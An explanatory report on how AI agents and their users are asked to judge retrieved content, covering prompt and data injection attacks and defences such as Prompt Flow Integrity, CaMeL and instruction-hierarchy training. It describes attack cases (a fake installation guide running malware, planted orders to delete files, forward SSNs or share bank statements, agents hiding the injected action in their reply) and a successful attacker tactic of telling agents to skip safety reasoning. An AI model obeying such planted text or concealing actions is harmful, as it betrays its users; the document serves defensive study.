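# Asking the user whether to trust what an AI agent has read: how the safeguard works and how far it can be relied on

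## Why an agent asks the user about what it has read

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by calling tools such as web search, email or a command shell. It acts with the user's authority, sending mail from their account, editing their files and running commands on their machine. Much of what it reads through these tools comes from other people. Anyone can publish a web page or send an email, so an attacker can write one in the hope that somebody's agent will act on it. One safeguard pauses the agent before such content can steer it, alerts the user, and asks whether they trust the content or whether the action may go ahead. The user, who may know little about security and mostly wants the task done, then makes the final decision.

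### How an agent reads and acts

Kim, Choi and Lee (2025), in *Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents*, describe the loop that most agents run. The developer writes a system prompt, which describes how the model should behave and which tools it has. The user adds a request. Both go into the agent's context, the text that the model takes as input. At each step the model processes the whole context and outputs either a final answer or a tool call, which is a request to use a tool with specific arguments, such as to send a particular email. The software around the model carries out the call and appends the result to the context. The loop repeats until the model outputs a final answer.

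A search result enters the same text as the user's request. The model generates a likely continuation of that whole text, so any word in it can affect the next action, whoever wrote it. An operating system can mark a region of memory as data, so that the processor refuses to run anything there as code, but language models have no equivalent mechanism. Developers can train a model to give retrieved text less authority. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) describes such training but concedes that robustness to prompt injection remains a hard, open problem. Kim and colleagues object that training only changes the probability that an attack succeeds, and that attackers have found ways around it.

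The agent's permissions make this worse. By default, an agent can call any of its tools at any time, including just after reading a stranger's web page. Someone who could only publish that page can then gain access to the user's inbox or shell. Kim and colleagues call this privilege escalation, the usual security term for gaining permissions one should not have.

Untrusted data is content that someone other than the user may have written or altered. The term refers only to the content's origin, and most untrusted data is harmless. OpenAI wrote in November 2025 that it had not yet seen attackers adopt prompt injection on a significant scale. That statement is now old for this field, but alert designers still need to consider that a system that asks about every piece of untrusted data will mostly ask about harmless content.

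### An installation guide from an attacker

The example used throughout comes from Kim and colleagues. A user asks an agent with a web search tool and a shell to find a program's installation guide and follow it. The search returns a README, the text file that introduces a software project, from a fake copy of the project's repository. One step in its installation guide is to download and run a script. Both the guide and the script look ordinary, but the script installs malware. The agent follows the guide, and the attacker gains control of the machine.

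By contrast, in another attack from the same paper, a user asks for a summary of recent news, and one of the pages the agent retrieves contains hidden instructions to delete all the files on the user's system. This is prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in untrusted data to make the agent do what the attacker wants. Summarizing news doesn't require deleting files, so the action visibly conflicts with the request.

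The attack through the installation guide is a case of data injection, in which false or harmful content contains no command to the agent but misleads it as it does what the user asked. The guide's instructions are written for anyone who wants to install the program, and the agent follows them because of the user's request. Data injection can also work without changing what the agent does next. If the user asks the agent to email a news summary to a colleague, and one of the articles contains a phishing link, the agent may send the email as requested but include the attacker's link.

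OpenAI uses "prompt injection" more broadly, to include attacks such as an email whose misinformation leads an agent to find the user's bank statements and send them to the attacker. The narrower usage is worth keeping because the two kinds of attack need different defences. A model that perfectly ignored every instruction the user had not endorsed would leave the files alone in the news example, but it would still install the malware, because the user told it to follow the guide.

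Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide*, which covers a browser agent, prohibits the agent from completing instructions from emails or web content under any permission setting. Taken strictly, such a rule would block genuine installation guides as well as malicious ones, even when the user wants the guide followed. Asking the user is the obvious way to keep the task possible, since the user at least knows what they meant by the request. It is much less clear whether they know enough about the guide to decide if it can be trusted.

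### What the system can ask, and what the user has to know

A trust question asks whether the user trusts a piece of retrieved content or its source. Kim and colleagues built a prototype that tracks untrusted data through the agent's work. In the installation case, its alert asks whether the user fully trusts the instructions that the agent has extracted. To answer well, the user needs to know things from outside the conversation, such as who published the page, whether that publisher really makes the program, and whether anybody has altered the text since. Recognising the program's name doesn't help, because the fake repository has the same name. Knowing that the source is good isn't enough either, since reputable sites host comments and reviews from strangers. Microsoft's *Understand trust and safety for AI agents*, written for users of the code editor Visual Studio Code, warns that retrieved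 content is not automatically a trustworthy instruction, even when it comes from a service the user has authorised.

In an action approval, the user decides whether one particular tool call may run, which requires knowing what the call will do and whether the task needs it. This works well for the news page, because anybody who remembers asking for a news summary can see that a request to delete files looks wrong, even without security training. It works badly for the installation guide, where the prompt shows a command that downloads a script from some address and runs it, because many honest guides contain the same kind of command. Microsoft's *Secure development with AI in VS Code* advises users to check the actual commands, paths and web addresses in a tool call rather than rely on the agent's explanation. A user who follows this advice finds an address and must then work out whose it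 is, so judging the action again depends on judging the source.

A wrong answer can also do more harm than the user might expect from the prompt. According to Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, its coding agent, the boundary around the working folder is enforced only by a permission prompt, so a shell command that the user approves can write anywhere the user's account can.

A plan approval asks the user to accept or reject a whole plan before work starts. Claude in Chrome does this in its manual mode, where the plan names the websites the agent will use and the approach it will take. Once the user approves, the agent works within those limits and stops again for sensitive steps such as downloading a file. This question requires the least technical knowledge, because the user compares the plan with their own goal, which they know best. But a plan such as "Search for the guide, open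 it, carry out the steps" looks equally reasonable whether the guide is genuine or fake, because the agent has not read it yet. The list of websites helps only a user who already knows the program's official address.

So a user can be right about the plan, and right that installing software involves running a script, but still give the attacker access.

### Which safeguards products use

In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) surveyed 59 academic papers and 21 production agent systems as of April 2026. They sorted the ways a person takes part in an agent's security into five categories.

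| Safeguard | What the person does | Production systems (of 21) | Papers (of 59) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope configuration | Sets which tools, files and networks the agent can reach | 16 | 4 |
| Runtime approval | Accepts or rejects something while the agent waits | 15 | 5 |
| Policy specification | Writes rules for what the agent may do | 14 | 13 |
| Trust labelling | Marks data, tools or channels as trusted or untrusted | 0 | 8 |
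| Intent anchoring | Nothing extra; the system checks actions against the original request | 0 | 5 |

The survey's runtime approval category covers both action approval and plan approval, so the figure of 15 does not show how many products ask for each. The exact counts are also uncertain. The detailed listing for policy specification has fourteen entries, but three are for Claude Code and two are for the code editor Cursor, which leaves eleven distinct products. The listing for runtime approval names thirteen products, two fewer than the headline figure. Wang and colleagues worked from public documentation, engineering blogs and similar material, and they acknowledge that the products may include more mechanisms than are publicly disclosed. Even with these uncertainties, most products ask about actions, and the survey found none that lets users label data as trusted.

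Wang and colleagues treat the contrast as support for keeping humans involved in security decisions. But what companies chose to build is weak evidence of how well users answer, and those choices can change quickly. The survey describes Claude Code as asking by default. According to Anthropic's more recent documentation, interactive sessions in the terminal and in Visual Studio Code start in a mode where a separate model reviews actions in the user's place and blocks those it classifies as unsafe. Users can still get approval prompts by choosing the manual mode.

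Several well-known products explicitly ask users about trust, which makes the zero for trust labelling look odd at first. Claude Code shows a trust dialog when a user starts it in a folder they haven't trusted before. Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent, has a similar one. Google's *Trusted Folders* explains that the dialog flags dangerous settings in the folder, such as automatic approval of certain tools, and that in an untrusted folder the program runs in a restricted "safe mode" that ignores the folder's settings. Claude in Chrome offers to "always allow" actions on a website, and Anthropic tells users to accept only for sites they completely trust.

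Microsoft's *Manage approvals and permissions* describes the closest match, a version of the Visual Studio Code agent that asks for two approvals when it fetches a web page. The first lets the agent contact the address and guards against sending data to a bad site. The second lets the fetched content into the conversation, and Microsoft gives prompt injection as the reason for it. Even a site on the user's list of trusted domains needs the second approval unless the user has waived it. For the installation guide, the user would see what the page contains and decide whether the model may have it, which is nearly the same as deciding whether to trust the page.

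None of this counts as trust labelling under Wang and colleagues' definition, which requires a person to attach a label to data, a tool, an agent or a channel, and the system to carry that label along as the agent works and use it to gate later decisions. The survey classifies folder trust in Copilot CLI, GitHub's command-line agent, as scope configuration, since the user grants it only once. The site permissions in Claude in Chrome fit there too, because they determine where the agent may act. Microsoft's approval step for fetched content is closer to trust labelling, but once the user approves a page, its text joins the rest of the context, and the documentation describes no label that follows it. If the agent proposes a shell command ten steps later, the user gets no reminder that the command came from a page they approved.

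The zero therefore applies only to labels that travel with the data. Products often ask users whom or what they trust, but usually about something large, such as a folder or a whole site, and usually before the agent has read the text that matters. Only one product feature discussed here asks about the text itself. Microsoft has deprecated the version of the agent that contains it and plans to remove that version in February 2027. In the replacement, the user approves contacting the address but is not separately asked to review the page before the model uses it.

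Microsoft writes that trust permits access or execution but "doesn't certify that every result or action is safe". Users may well understand "trust" differently. Someone who clicks it on an installation guide could mean that they recognise the site, that they have read the steps and found them sensible, or that they want the program installed soon.

In the worked example by Kim and colleagues, the user reads the alert, does not want to run an unknown script, and refuses, so the attack fails. But Kim and colleagues also assume that the user is not a security expert and may not know whether a given tool call is safe, and this user had asked for the program. If the user clicks yes instead, the system treats the guide as trusted, and the agent follows it with all the user's permissions. Approval does not change who wrote the guide or what the script does, which raises the question of what it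 establishes.

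## When the model itself notices instructions and asks

In most of the products described above, ordinary software prompts the user when it detects that the agent is about to run a command or open a page. The model can also write to the user itself when it reads a page and finds instructions that the user never mentioned, before acting on them. A model can compare what the text means with what the user requested, which a fixed rule about shell commands cannot do, but the safeguard then depends on how the model behaves.

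### The rule on instructions in retrieved content

OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document that sets out how the company wants its models to behave, ranks instructions by authority. Root rules come first, and nobody can override them in a conversation. Below them come OpenAI's system-level instructions, then the developer's, then the user's, then guidelines that context alone can override. The October 2025 edition places tool outputs, file attachments, images and quoted text below all of these, with no authority by default (OpenAI, 2025). If a web page contains an order to forward the user's mail, the model should treat the order as information about the page and not follow it.

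The default no longer applies when the user gives the content authority. Users do this explicitly when they write "Follow the steps in this guide", and implicitly when they ask a coding agent to add a feature, because programmers expect the agent to respect the project's README and similar files. OpenAI therefore asks the model to use judgment. It should ignore instructions that are clearly unrelated to the task and follow those that are clearly intended and low in risk. If the user might have intended an instruction but following it could cause serious side effects, the model should ask for clarification. Otherwise it should proceed on its best guess and state the assumption prominently in its final answer. Trust also depends on the source. An instruction file in the user's working folder deserves more trust than a stray text file among the downloads, and a random web page deserves none.

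This rule is hard to apply to the fake installation guide from the previous section. The user clearly wanted the agent to follow a guide, the guide comes from a web page, and running a script can have serious effects, so the model should probably ask. But the same is true of every genuine guide on the web. A model that applied the rule strictly would ask at every installation, while one that asked only about unusual-looking steps would follow the fake guide without asking.

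OpenAI has revised the Spec since, most recently on October 29, 2026. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that the changes include an update to the ranking of instructions and new guidance on supporting human oversight. The commentator thezvi compared the old and new texts in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found that the ranking is fundamentally unchanged and that OpenAI now names manipulation by third parties as one of the main risks. The principle on controlling side effects moved from root level to user level, so a user can now explicitly override it, which could affect how often models ask.

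### How developers train models towards the rule

OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) describes training models to rank system messages above developers, developers above users, and users above tools. The training uses reinforcement learning, which strengthens responses that earn a reward. Each exercise is a short conversation with conflicting instructions. For example, a message with higher authority might require the model to answer only yes or no, while a message with lower authority is designed to make it break that requirement. The model writes the next message, and a short program checks whether it obeyed the instruction with higher authority.

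OpenAI deliberately kept the exercises simple, because a model can fail a complicated one by misinterpreting the task, even if it can prioritize instructions correctly. Using another model as the judge adds that model's mistakes to the training. OpenAI also had to rule out shortcuts, since a model may learn to refuse everything if that earns rewards.

After this training, a version of GPT-5 Mini scored 0.95 on an internal test of conflicts between system and user messages, up from 0.84. It also resisted prompt injection better on an academic benchmark and on a fixed set of attacks that OpenAI had collected.

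These exercises teach the model which instruction to obey. OpenAI says it wants the model to ignore malicious instructions in tool output, and in its published example the trained model reports the user's next calendar event and disregards the attacker's text. Knowing when to interrupt the user is a different skill, and probably harder to train this way, because a short program can't easily check whether a question was worth asking, the way it can check a yes-or-no answer.

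Anthropic also trains its models to refuse injected instructions. When it released Claude Opus 4.5, it said that it plants injections in simulated web content and rewards the model for identifying them and refusing to comply. *Use Claude in Chrome safely*, Anthropic's current guidance for its browser agent, describes the same goal, including for instructions that appear authoritative or urgent. The approval requests it describes come from elsewhere in the product, such as confirmations before a download and a separate model that checks each action.

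There is little public evidence on how well models follow the Spec's rule under attack. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, tested OpenAI's models on 596 prompts covering the text-only parts of the Spec, and GPT-5.4 Thinking complied on 87 percent. But the prompts describe simple everyday situations, and the test leaves out agents and adversarial tricks. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) acknowledges that training can lag behind the Spec, and that a model may give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons, then behave differently in a new situation.

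### Ignore, report or ask

A model that notices an embedded instruction can ignore it silently, ignore it and tell the user, or stop and ask the user whether to follow it, quoting the instruction and naming its source.

In most cases, the model should ignore the instructions without mentioning them. In one example in the Spec, a web page contains an instruction for language models to include a certain link in their answers. The correct response leaves the link out and doesn't comment. The user wanted something else, and a report would take their attention without giving them anything to decide. Repeating the attacker's words could also do harm. If the model quotes a message about an urgent problem with the user's account, the user might believe it even though the model didn't. But when the model stays silent, the user never learns that the page contains an attack. And if the model wrongly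 ignored a genuine instruction, the user may only find out later that part of the job is missing.

Telling the user fixes both problems with little trouble. In another example from the Spec, a user pastes in an article on productivity and asks for an email that shares its tips. The pasted text ends with an order to search the user's mail for "SSN" (social security number) and forward any matches to a stranger. The model drafts the email without waiting for an answer, then mentions the order and asks whether the user wants it carried out or whether it came along with the copied text. A user who never replies is safe, because the model will send nothing unless the user asks again.

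Stopping to ask makes sense when the model can't safely guess either way. In the Spec's example, a user tells the agent to follow the security updates on the company's internal wiki, but an attacker has altered the page to include instructions to disable two-factor authentication and give outside accounts administrative access. Ignoring the whole page would leave the user's task undone, and following all of it would expose the company to the attacker. The model therefore describes the suspicious instructions, explains why they look wrong, and asks the user to confirm that it should follow them.

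An exact quotation would be better than a description here, because the model would be writing the description just after reading text meant to influence it. The model should also name the page, so that the user can check with the IT department, and ask about the two directives separately from the routine updates, so that a user who hurriedly approves the updates doesn't approve the directives too.

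Stopping to ask has a drawback even when the question is good. OpenAI warns in the Spec that repeated confirmations for trivial actions could teach users to confirm everything. This is a reason for an agent to stop and ask only about instructions that the user may have wanted and where a mistake would be serious.

### When the user has delegated the reading

Anthropic's guidance illustrates prompt injection with a to-do list that contains an invisible instruction for Claude to retrieve the user's bank statements and share them in the document. If the user has said, "Do what is on my to-do list," the rule that retrieved instructions have no authority doesn't settle the case, because the user has just given the list authority. A model that ignored every instruction in the list couldn't do the task.

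Say the list has entries for renewing library books, sending Anna some photos and putting the March bank statements in a shared folder. The agent can renew the books without asking, but under the Spec it should ask before sharing the bank statements. People do share statements with an accountant or a partner, so the entry is plausible, but if an attacker planted it, the user can't undo the leak.

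The model could first look for clues, such as whether other people can edit the list. Invisible text would be almost conclusive, since users can't mean to delegate a line they can't see. But an agent that receives only the extracted text may not be able to tell which lines were visible.

The user can answer this question easily because they know whether they wrote the line. With the installation guide, they would have to judge a stranger's work. A question from the model is therefore most useful when somebody may have secretly added text to content that the user wrote or knows well.

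The agent could also read the whole list, show what it intends to do and ask for one confirmation. In a similar example in the Spec, the model proposes the bookings, a $4,000 budget and a 24-hour limit before it starts arranging a business trip. Unlike the plan for the installation guide, the plan for the list comes after the agent has done the reading, so it would include the planted line if the agent described its intentions honestly.

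Users can also delegate in advance. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* describes an example from the October 2026 Spec in which a user lets the model pay a supplier's recurring invoices below $5,000 without asking. The model must still stop in a case involving the supplier's bank details. An attacker's account number on a familiar-looking invoice would be data injection, but a model with access to earlier invoices could notice that the number was different. So a model can sometimes catch false data as well as planted commands, but only if it has something reliable to compare the data with.

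### The model that must ask may already be compromised

This safeguard depends on the model still working for the user when it decides whether to ask, but by then its context includes the attacker's text. If the injection works, the model may not ask at all, or may ask in a way that makes the attacker's action sound routine.

The user's answer makes a difference only when the model suspects an attack but isn't sure enough to refuse. If the model confidently recognises an attack, it can refuse without asking, and telling the user mainly keeps them informed. If the attack succeeds completely, the user won't get an honest question.

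*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a large public competition that tested how often attackers could get a model to act for them without telling the user. The security company Gray Swan AI ran it with government AI institutes from Britain and the United States and several AI developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. The 41 scenarios covered agents that call tools, write code or operate a computer through its screen. In each, the participant controlled one piece of content that the agent would read, such as the body of an email. In one scenario, a user asks which emails are urgent, and a fake marketing email contains instructions to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary.

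For each submitted attack, a program checked whether the agent had carried out the harmful action, and a language model judged whether the final reply hid both the injection and the action. An attack had to pass both tests in 32 of the 41 scenarios. Seven scenarios tested only the action, and two tested only the reply.

The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 (roughly 3 percent) succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even Claude Opus 4.5 failed at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios from the main rounds. Successes kept accumulating roughly in proportion to attempts, so continued attempts produced more successes against every model.

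Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action in about 16 percent of attempts, roughly twice its overall rate of 8.5 percent. In about half of the harmful runs, then, the reply also passed the judge. In many of the others the reply presumably revealed something, for example that the agent had forwarded the user's mail, but by then it was too late for the user to prevent the action.

The participants could see the conversation and knew the exact action they had to trigger. Real attackers usually don't have this information, so Dziemian and colleagues treat the rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks. The models also date from 2025, and newer ones may do better. When the researchers reran a selection of successful attacks, 45 percent worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16 percent on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. The rates also don't show how often models asked the user, because an attempt counted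 as a failure whether the model ignored the injection or asked about it.

One of the attackers' most successful strategies was to tell the agent to stop thinking critically, skip its safety reasoning or suppress its doubts. Such instructions target the doubts that lead a model to ask the user. The strategy worked in about 4 percent of the attempts that used it.

### What a question from the model can cover

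A model's question to the user can help when an instruction stands out from the user's request, the user is likely to recognise whether it belongs, and the attack hasn't already succeeded. The pasted article, the altered wiki page and the planted line on the to-do list can all meet these conditions. The installation guide doesn't meet the first two.

Other attacks give the user no visible sign. OpenAI describes a page that manipulates a model into loading a web address with private data written into it. The attacker then reads the data in their server logs. The agent may make this request in the background, for example by loading an image, while the conversation looks normal. Anthropic advises users to stop the task if Claude suddenly discusses unrelated topics or opens unexpected websites, but that advice only helps if the user can see signs of the attack.

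Developers therefore add software that doesn't rely on the model's suspicion. In Anthropic's tests of its browser agent with Claude Opus 4.5, 8.0 percent of attacks succeeded against the model alone and 1.4 percent succeeded with improved safeguards, including scanners that flag suspicious content. Anthropic puts the rate for its current configuration below 0.08 percent. These figures come from the company's own tests with techniques it already knew to be effective, and a new technique could succeed more often.

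Dziemian and colleagues also conclude that training the model isn't enough, and call for systems that restrict what an agent can do and keep untrusted content from controlling its actions. Software that tracks where data came from can pause a tool call because it depends on a stranger's page, even when the model detects no problem with it. The software would pause on the genuine installation guide as well as the fake one.

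## Deciding when to ask by tracking untrusted data

To pause a tool call that depends on an untrusted web page, software must first detect that dependence. In an ordinary program, the code determines where every value goes, so a tracking tool can mark a value that came from outside and follow the mark through each calculation. A language model has no such fixed paths, and measuring how much one passage influenced its output would usually require inspecting the model's internals, which most commercial services don't allow. To be safe, a tracker would have to mark everything the agent did after its first web search, and the user would get an alert at almost every step.

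Kim and colleagues avoid this problem by keeping untrusted text away from the model that acts. Their system, Prompt Flow Integrity (PFI), gives that model a numbered placeholder instead of the text. Ordinary software can track each placeholder exactly, and it alerts the user when the text a placeholder stands for is about to reach a sensitive tool, the final answer or the acting model itself.

### Two agents with different permissions

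PFI splits the agent into a trusted agent and an untrusted agent. The trusted agent receives the user's request, plans the work and calls the tools. Its context holds only trusted data: the system prompt, the request, results from sources that the system's policy marks as trusted, and anything the model derived from these alone. The untrusted agent reads everything else. It runs only when the trusted agent sends it a query, starts with a fresh context each time, and sees nothing of the user's task or private data beyond what the query contains.

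Each agent has an access token, a credential that tools check before they run. Many web services already use such tokens. A Google Drive token, for example, can limit a program to certain files or to read-only access. The trusted agent's privileged token gives it access to every tool with the user's full permissions, while the untrusted agent's unprivileged token gives it no access by default. In their experiments, Kim and colleagues let the untrusted agent read web pages and public files and use a shell isolated from the rest of the machine.

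In the news example, this division is enough to stop the hidden order to delete the user's files, whatever the user knows or clicks. The untrusted agent reads the page and might try to obey the order, but its token doesn't give it access to those files.

### Placeholders for untrusted text

When a tool returns untrusted data, PFI stores the text in a separate table and puts a data ID, such as #DATA0, into the trusted agent's context. For example, if the agent searches for a conference, it may get back #DATA0 for a web page's address and #DATA1 for the page's text. The agent's system prompt explains what these IDs are and how to use them.

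The trusted agent can pass on an ID without seeing the data it stands for. If the agent writes an email with #DATA0 in the body, PFI replaces the ID with the real address just before the email is sent.

The trusted agent can also have the untrusted agent work on the text. It sends a query that names the IDs to read and the form of the answer, for example a date and a location. The untrusted agent reads the raw page and fills in the form, and PFI stores the answers as #DATA2 and #DATA3. The trusted agent can then put the date in an email without seeing its value. Because the trusted agent chooses the field names in the query, it could leak a small amount of private information to the untrusted agent through them. Kim and colleagues accept this risk because no attacker's text has influenced the choice of names.

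PFI also records where each piece of data came from. An answer from the untrusted agent inherits the origins of everything that agent read for the query, because nobody can tell which parts affected the answer. The tracking is therefore imprecise within a query but exact elsewhere. According to *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), a survey of the field, the main benefit of replacing data with variables is that this tracking wrongly labels fewer results as untrusted while keeping the guarantee strict.

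Some tasks need more than this. For example, an agent can't follow a guide without knowing its instructions. For such tasks, the trusted agent can request an answer of the type "prompt", which would let it read the text and act on it. PFI allows this only if the user agrees.

### What triggers an alert

PFI checks every tool call the trusted agent makes. If an argument contains a data ID and the untrusted agent's token wouldn't permit the call, PFI stops and asks the user. For example, a user who wants a news summary emailed to Alice gets an alert, because the summary comes from the web and the untrusted agent isn't allowed to send email. If the user instead sends Alice their own schedule from a calendar they have marked as trusted, PFI doesn't alert them, because it never turned the schedule into a data ID.

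The same check covers the final answer, because an attacker who controls the answer can mislead the user. So even a user who only wants a news summary gets an alert first, unless the news site is on the trusted list. In both cases, the user's approval releases the data for the intended use, but the trusted agent still sees only the ID.

A separate check looks for answers of the type "prompt" and triggers an alert asking whether the user fully trusts the content. If the user says yes, the raw text enters the trusted agent's context, where it has the same standing as the user's own request. Both kinds of alert show the data, its origin and its intended use, and offer to save the user's decision for later data from the same source.

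Fixed code performs these checks, so a web page can't bypass them with persuasive text, as it can when a model has to notice the attack. A model still decides when to request a "prompt", and it can decide badly. But if it requests ordinary text by mistake, the text stays hidden behind an ID. The task fails and the user loses time, but keeps control of the machine.

### The installation guide, step by step

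With PFI, the attack through the fake installation guide goes as follows:

1. The user asks the agent to find the program's installation guide and follow it. The request enters the trusted agent's context.
2. The trusted agent searches the web and gets the README from the fake repository. PFI treats web results as untrusted by default, so it stores the text and gives the agent a data ID.
3. The trusted agent sends the untrusted agent a query for the installation steps, with the answer type "prompt".
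4. The untrusted agent reads the README and extracts the steps, including the one that downloads and runs the attacker's script. It has no access to the user's real shell.
5. PFI detects the answer type, holds the steps back and asks the user whether they fully trust them.
6. If the user says no, the steps stay behind their ID and the agent can't carry them out. If the user says yes, the trusted agent reads them and follows them with the privileged token.

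The user is unlikely to be asked again. Once the trusted agent has read the steps, it writes the shell command itself, and the command contains no data ID for the first check to find. The script isn't tracked either, because the shell downloads and runs it without returning its contents to the agent as a tool result. By approving some readable instructions, the user therefore also approves a program that neither they nor either agent has read.

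The trusted agent could instead request a command from the guide as ordinary text and pass its ID to the shell. PFI would then show the user that one command, and approval would release only that command. However, a guide with five commands could produce five alerts.

An earlier design, f-secure LLM, also replaces untrusted data with references but never lets the data influence the plan. It can't follow any guide, so it would protect the user from the fake one. Kim and colleagues added the trust question to make such tasks possible, so when the software asks it, the user's judgment is the only protection left.

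### How many alerts the design saves

Kim and colleagues counted alerts on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 everyday tasks with email, cloud storage, messaging, travel and banking tools. They changed ten tasks to involve more untrusted data and added 97 data injection attacks to the benchmark's 609 prompt injections. They also used a smaller set of shell tasks from another benchmark, AgentBench.

*IsolateGPT* (2024), one of the systems they compared, limits its alerts differently. It proposes running each app, such as email or cloud storage, in its own compartment so that one app can't misuse another. A central planner decides in advance which apps the task needs. If an app then requests access to one outside the plan, such as when the email app requests the shell, the system warns the user and waits for approval.

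| System | Alerts per task, AgentDojo | Tasks attacked, AgentDojo | Alerts per task, AgentBench | Tasks attacked, AgentBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alert at every tool call | 4.11 | 0% | 1.84 | 0% |
| PFI | 1.49 | 0% | 1.05 | 0% |
| IsolateGPT | 0.04 | 72.16% | 0.26 | 84.21% |
| No alerts | 0 | 81.44% | 0 | 100% |

PFI cuts the number of alerts on AgentDojo by 64 percent compared with asking about every call. Its results of zero successful attacks should be read with caution, because the scoring counts any alert as a stopped attack, regardless of what a real user would click.

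IsolateGPT interrupts the user about once in 25 tasks but stops few attacks. It alerts the user only when the agent departs from the plan, and many attacks don't require a departure. If the user asks the agent to find and install a program, the planner would include both web search and the shell, so the fake guide could reach the shell without an alert. Attacks within a single app also pass unnoticed. *ACE* (2025), a paper on a competing architecture, shows that the planner is itself exposed. After each step, the app's output goes into the prompt of the central model that chooses the next app, so an attacker's text can reach the component that is supposed to contain it.

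These figures are probably somewhat unfair to IsolateGPT, because Kim and colleagues rebuilt it for their own test environment and many of the attacks exploit data injection, which it wasn't designed to stop. But they show that a low number of alerts is hard to interpret unless one also knows what passes without an alert.

The figure of 1.49 also depends on the researchers' handwritten list of trusted sources, whose content goes straight into the trusted agent's context. The list included government and university websites, the BBC, the *New York Times*, the user's company and several outside email addresses, including a travel company's promotions address. A shorter list would cause more alerts, but adding sources would give attackers more places where they could plant text without triggering an alert. University sites in particular host pages by thousands of people.

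Comparing PFI with asking about every call may also overstate how many interruptions it saves. Kim and colleagues name two products that asked about every call. But Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Neither Side Confirms*, read the source code of 41 popular open-source programs and toolkits for agents and found that 32 had no approval step by default. They also connected five inexpensive models to tools through four such toolkits, and four of the models carried out a planted order to delete data, in 479 of 960 runs altogether. For users of programs without an approval step, PFI would add one or two interruptions per task rather than remove three.

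The models in the PFI experiments all date from 2024, so the scores are mainly of historical interest. The table's figures are for GPT-4o, which completed 81 percent of the AgentDojo tasks without protection and 62 percent under PFI. Kim and colleagues examined 108 failures caused by PFI and traced more than half to the model using data IDs incorrectly, a mistake that newer models may make less often. PFI also took 63 percent longer on AgentDojo and used nearly twice as much text. The number of alerts depends on the model, even though the rules for raising them don't, because a model that plans differently will send data to different places.

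### Why "no false positives" doesn't mean few false alarms

Kim and colleagues report that PFI's alerts have no false positives, which they define as alerts about trusted data or unprivileged actions. PFI's design prevents both, because PFI raises an alert only when it finds a data ID or a "prompt" answer where its rules forbid one. An experiment could therefore have refuted the claim only if the code had a bug.

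The user probably defines a false alarm differently. Suppose one installation guide in a thousand is fake. PFI would stop all thousand installations, and by the researchers' definition every alert would be correct, because text from the web was about to become an instruction. But 999 of those alerts would interrupt someone following a genuine guide. An alert from PFI shows that a stranger's text is about to affect something important, but not whether the stranger is an attacker.

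The claim of no false negatives has a similar limit. The researchers searched the logs for untrusted text that had entered the trusted agent's context without approval and found none, which is good evidence that the tracking works. But this search can't detect an attack from a source that the policy trusts, because PFI never gives such content an ID.

### Approving one action or everything the agent has read

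The CaMeL system (Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) also separates a planning model from a quarantined model that reads untrusted data. According to *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), the planner writes its plan as a program that later tool results can't change. Each value in the program has labels for where it came from and who may see it. CaMeL checks these labels against a policy before every tool call. If a call violates the policy, CaMeL blocks it or asks a person to approve it.

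Kolluri and colleagues set out how such labels work, following FIDES, a related system from Microsoft. Data is either trusted (T) or untrusted (U), and anything that the agent derives from both is untrusted, which they write as T ⊔ U = U. Secrecy labels list the people who may read the data. If A, B and C may read one document, and B, C and D may read another, then only B and C may read a summary of both. Two rules use these labels:

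- The agent may take an action with real consequences, such as paying a bill, only if trusted data alone led to the decision.
- The agent may send data out if trusted data alone led to the decision, or if every recipient is already allowed to read what it sends.

When a CaMeL call fails the policy and a person approves it, the approval releases only that call. The person is approving an action, although CaMeL prompts for approval much more selectively than a product that does so for every command. CaMeL has no equivalent of PFI's trust question. It could carry out a plan to "run the command in the guide", with the command as a hidden value that the policy would flag, but it couldn't read the guide and then work out what to do.

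A version of CaMeL for agents that operate a computer through its screen has to rely more heavily on the user. Seip, Markovinović and Hein (2026), in *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use*, explain that this version restricts the quarantined model to very short answers so that an attacker can't pass a message to the planner. If the task needs a longer answer, the system asks the user to confirm. They object that even short answers aren't safe, because a single yes or no can be enough to send the planner down a path the attacker prefers. Their own system checks values against independent sources without asking the user.

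FIDES lets the planner open a hidden value, but the planner's whole context then counts as untrusted, and every later action with real consequences fails the policy. *APPA* (2026) criticises designs in which trust can only go down, because an agent that has read one untrusted document gets stuck for the rest of the task. Kolluri and colleagues' system, Prudentia, solves this by letting the planner ask the user to endorse a piece of data before opening it. If the user agrees, the data becomes trusted and the agent keeps its permissions.

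For example, an email might contain a to-do list with ten items. If the user endorses the email when the agent reads it, that one approval covers all ten actions. Otherwise, the user has to approve each action separately.

To measure the effect, the researchers count the policy violations that a person would have to approve in the tasks the agent completes. On AgentDojo with OpenAI's o4-mini model, this total was 36.8 for FIDES and 19.2 for Prudentia, while the share of completed tasks hardly differed (75.7 and 73.2 percent). The researchers also report the share of tasks an agent can finish without asking anyone. With o3-mini, this was 24 percent for an agent that needs approval for every action with real consequences, 50 percent for FIDES and 59 percent for Prudentia. None of these runs included attacks, and the researchers assumed that the person would approve every request.

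That assumption leaves out a risk of asking only once. Suppose one of the ten items is a planted request to share bank statements, as in the earlier to-do list. With ten separate approvals, the user would see that request and could refuse it. Prudentia replaces those approvals with one endorsement of the whole email, which saves nine questions but removes the one that would have exposed the attack. Once the user endorses the email, the planted request becomes trusted too, and under the second rule above, a decision based on trusted data is enough to allow the statements to be shared.

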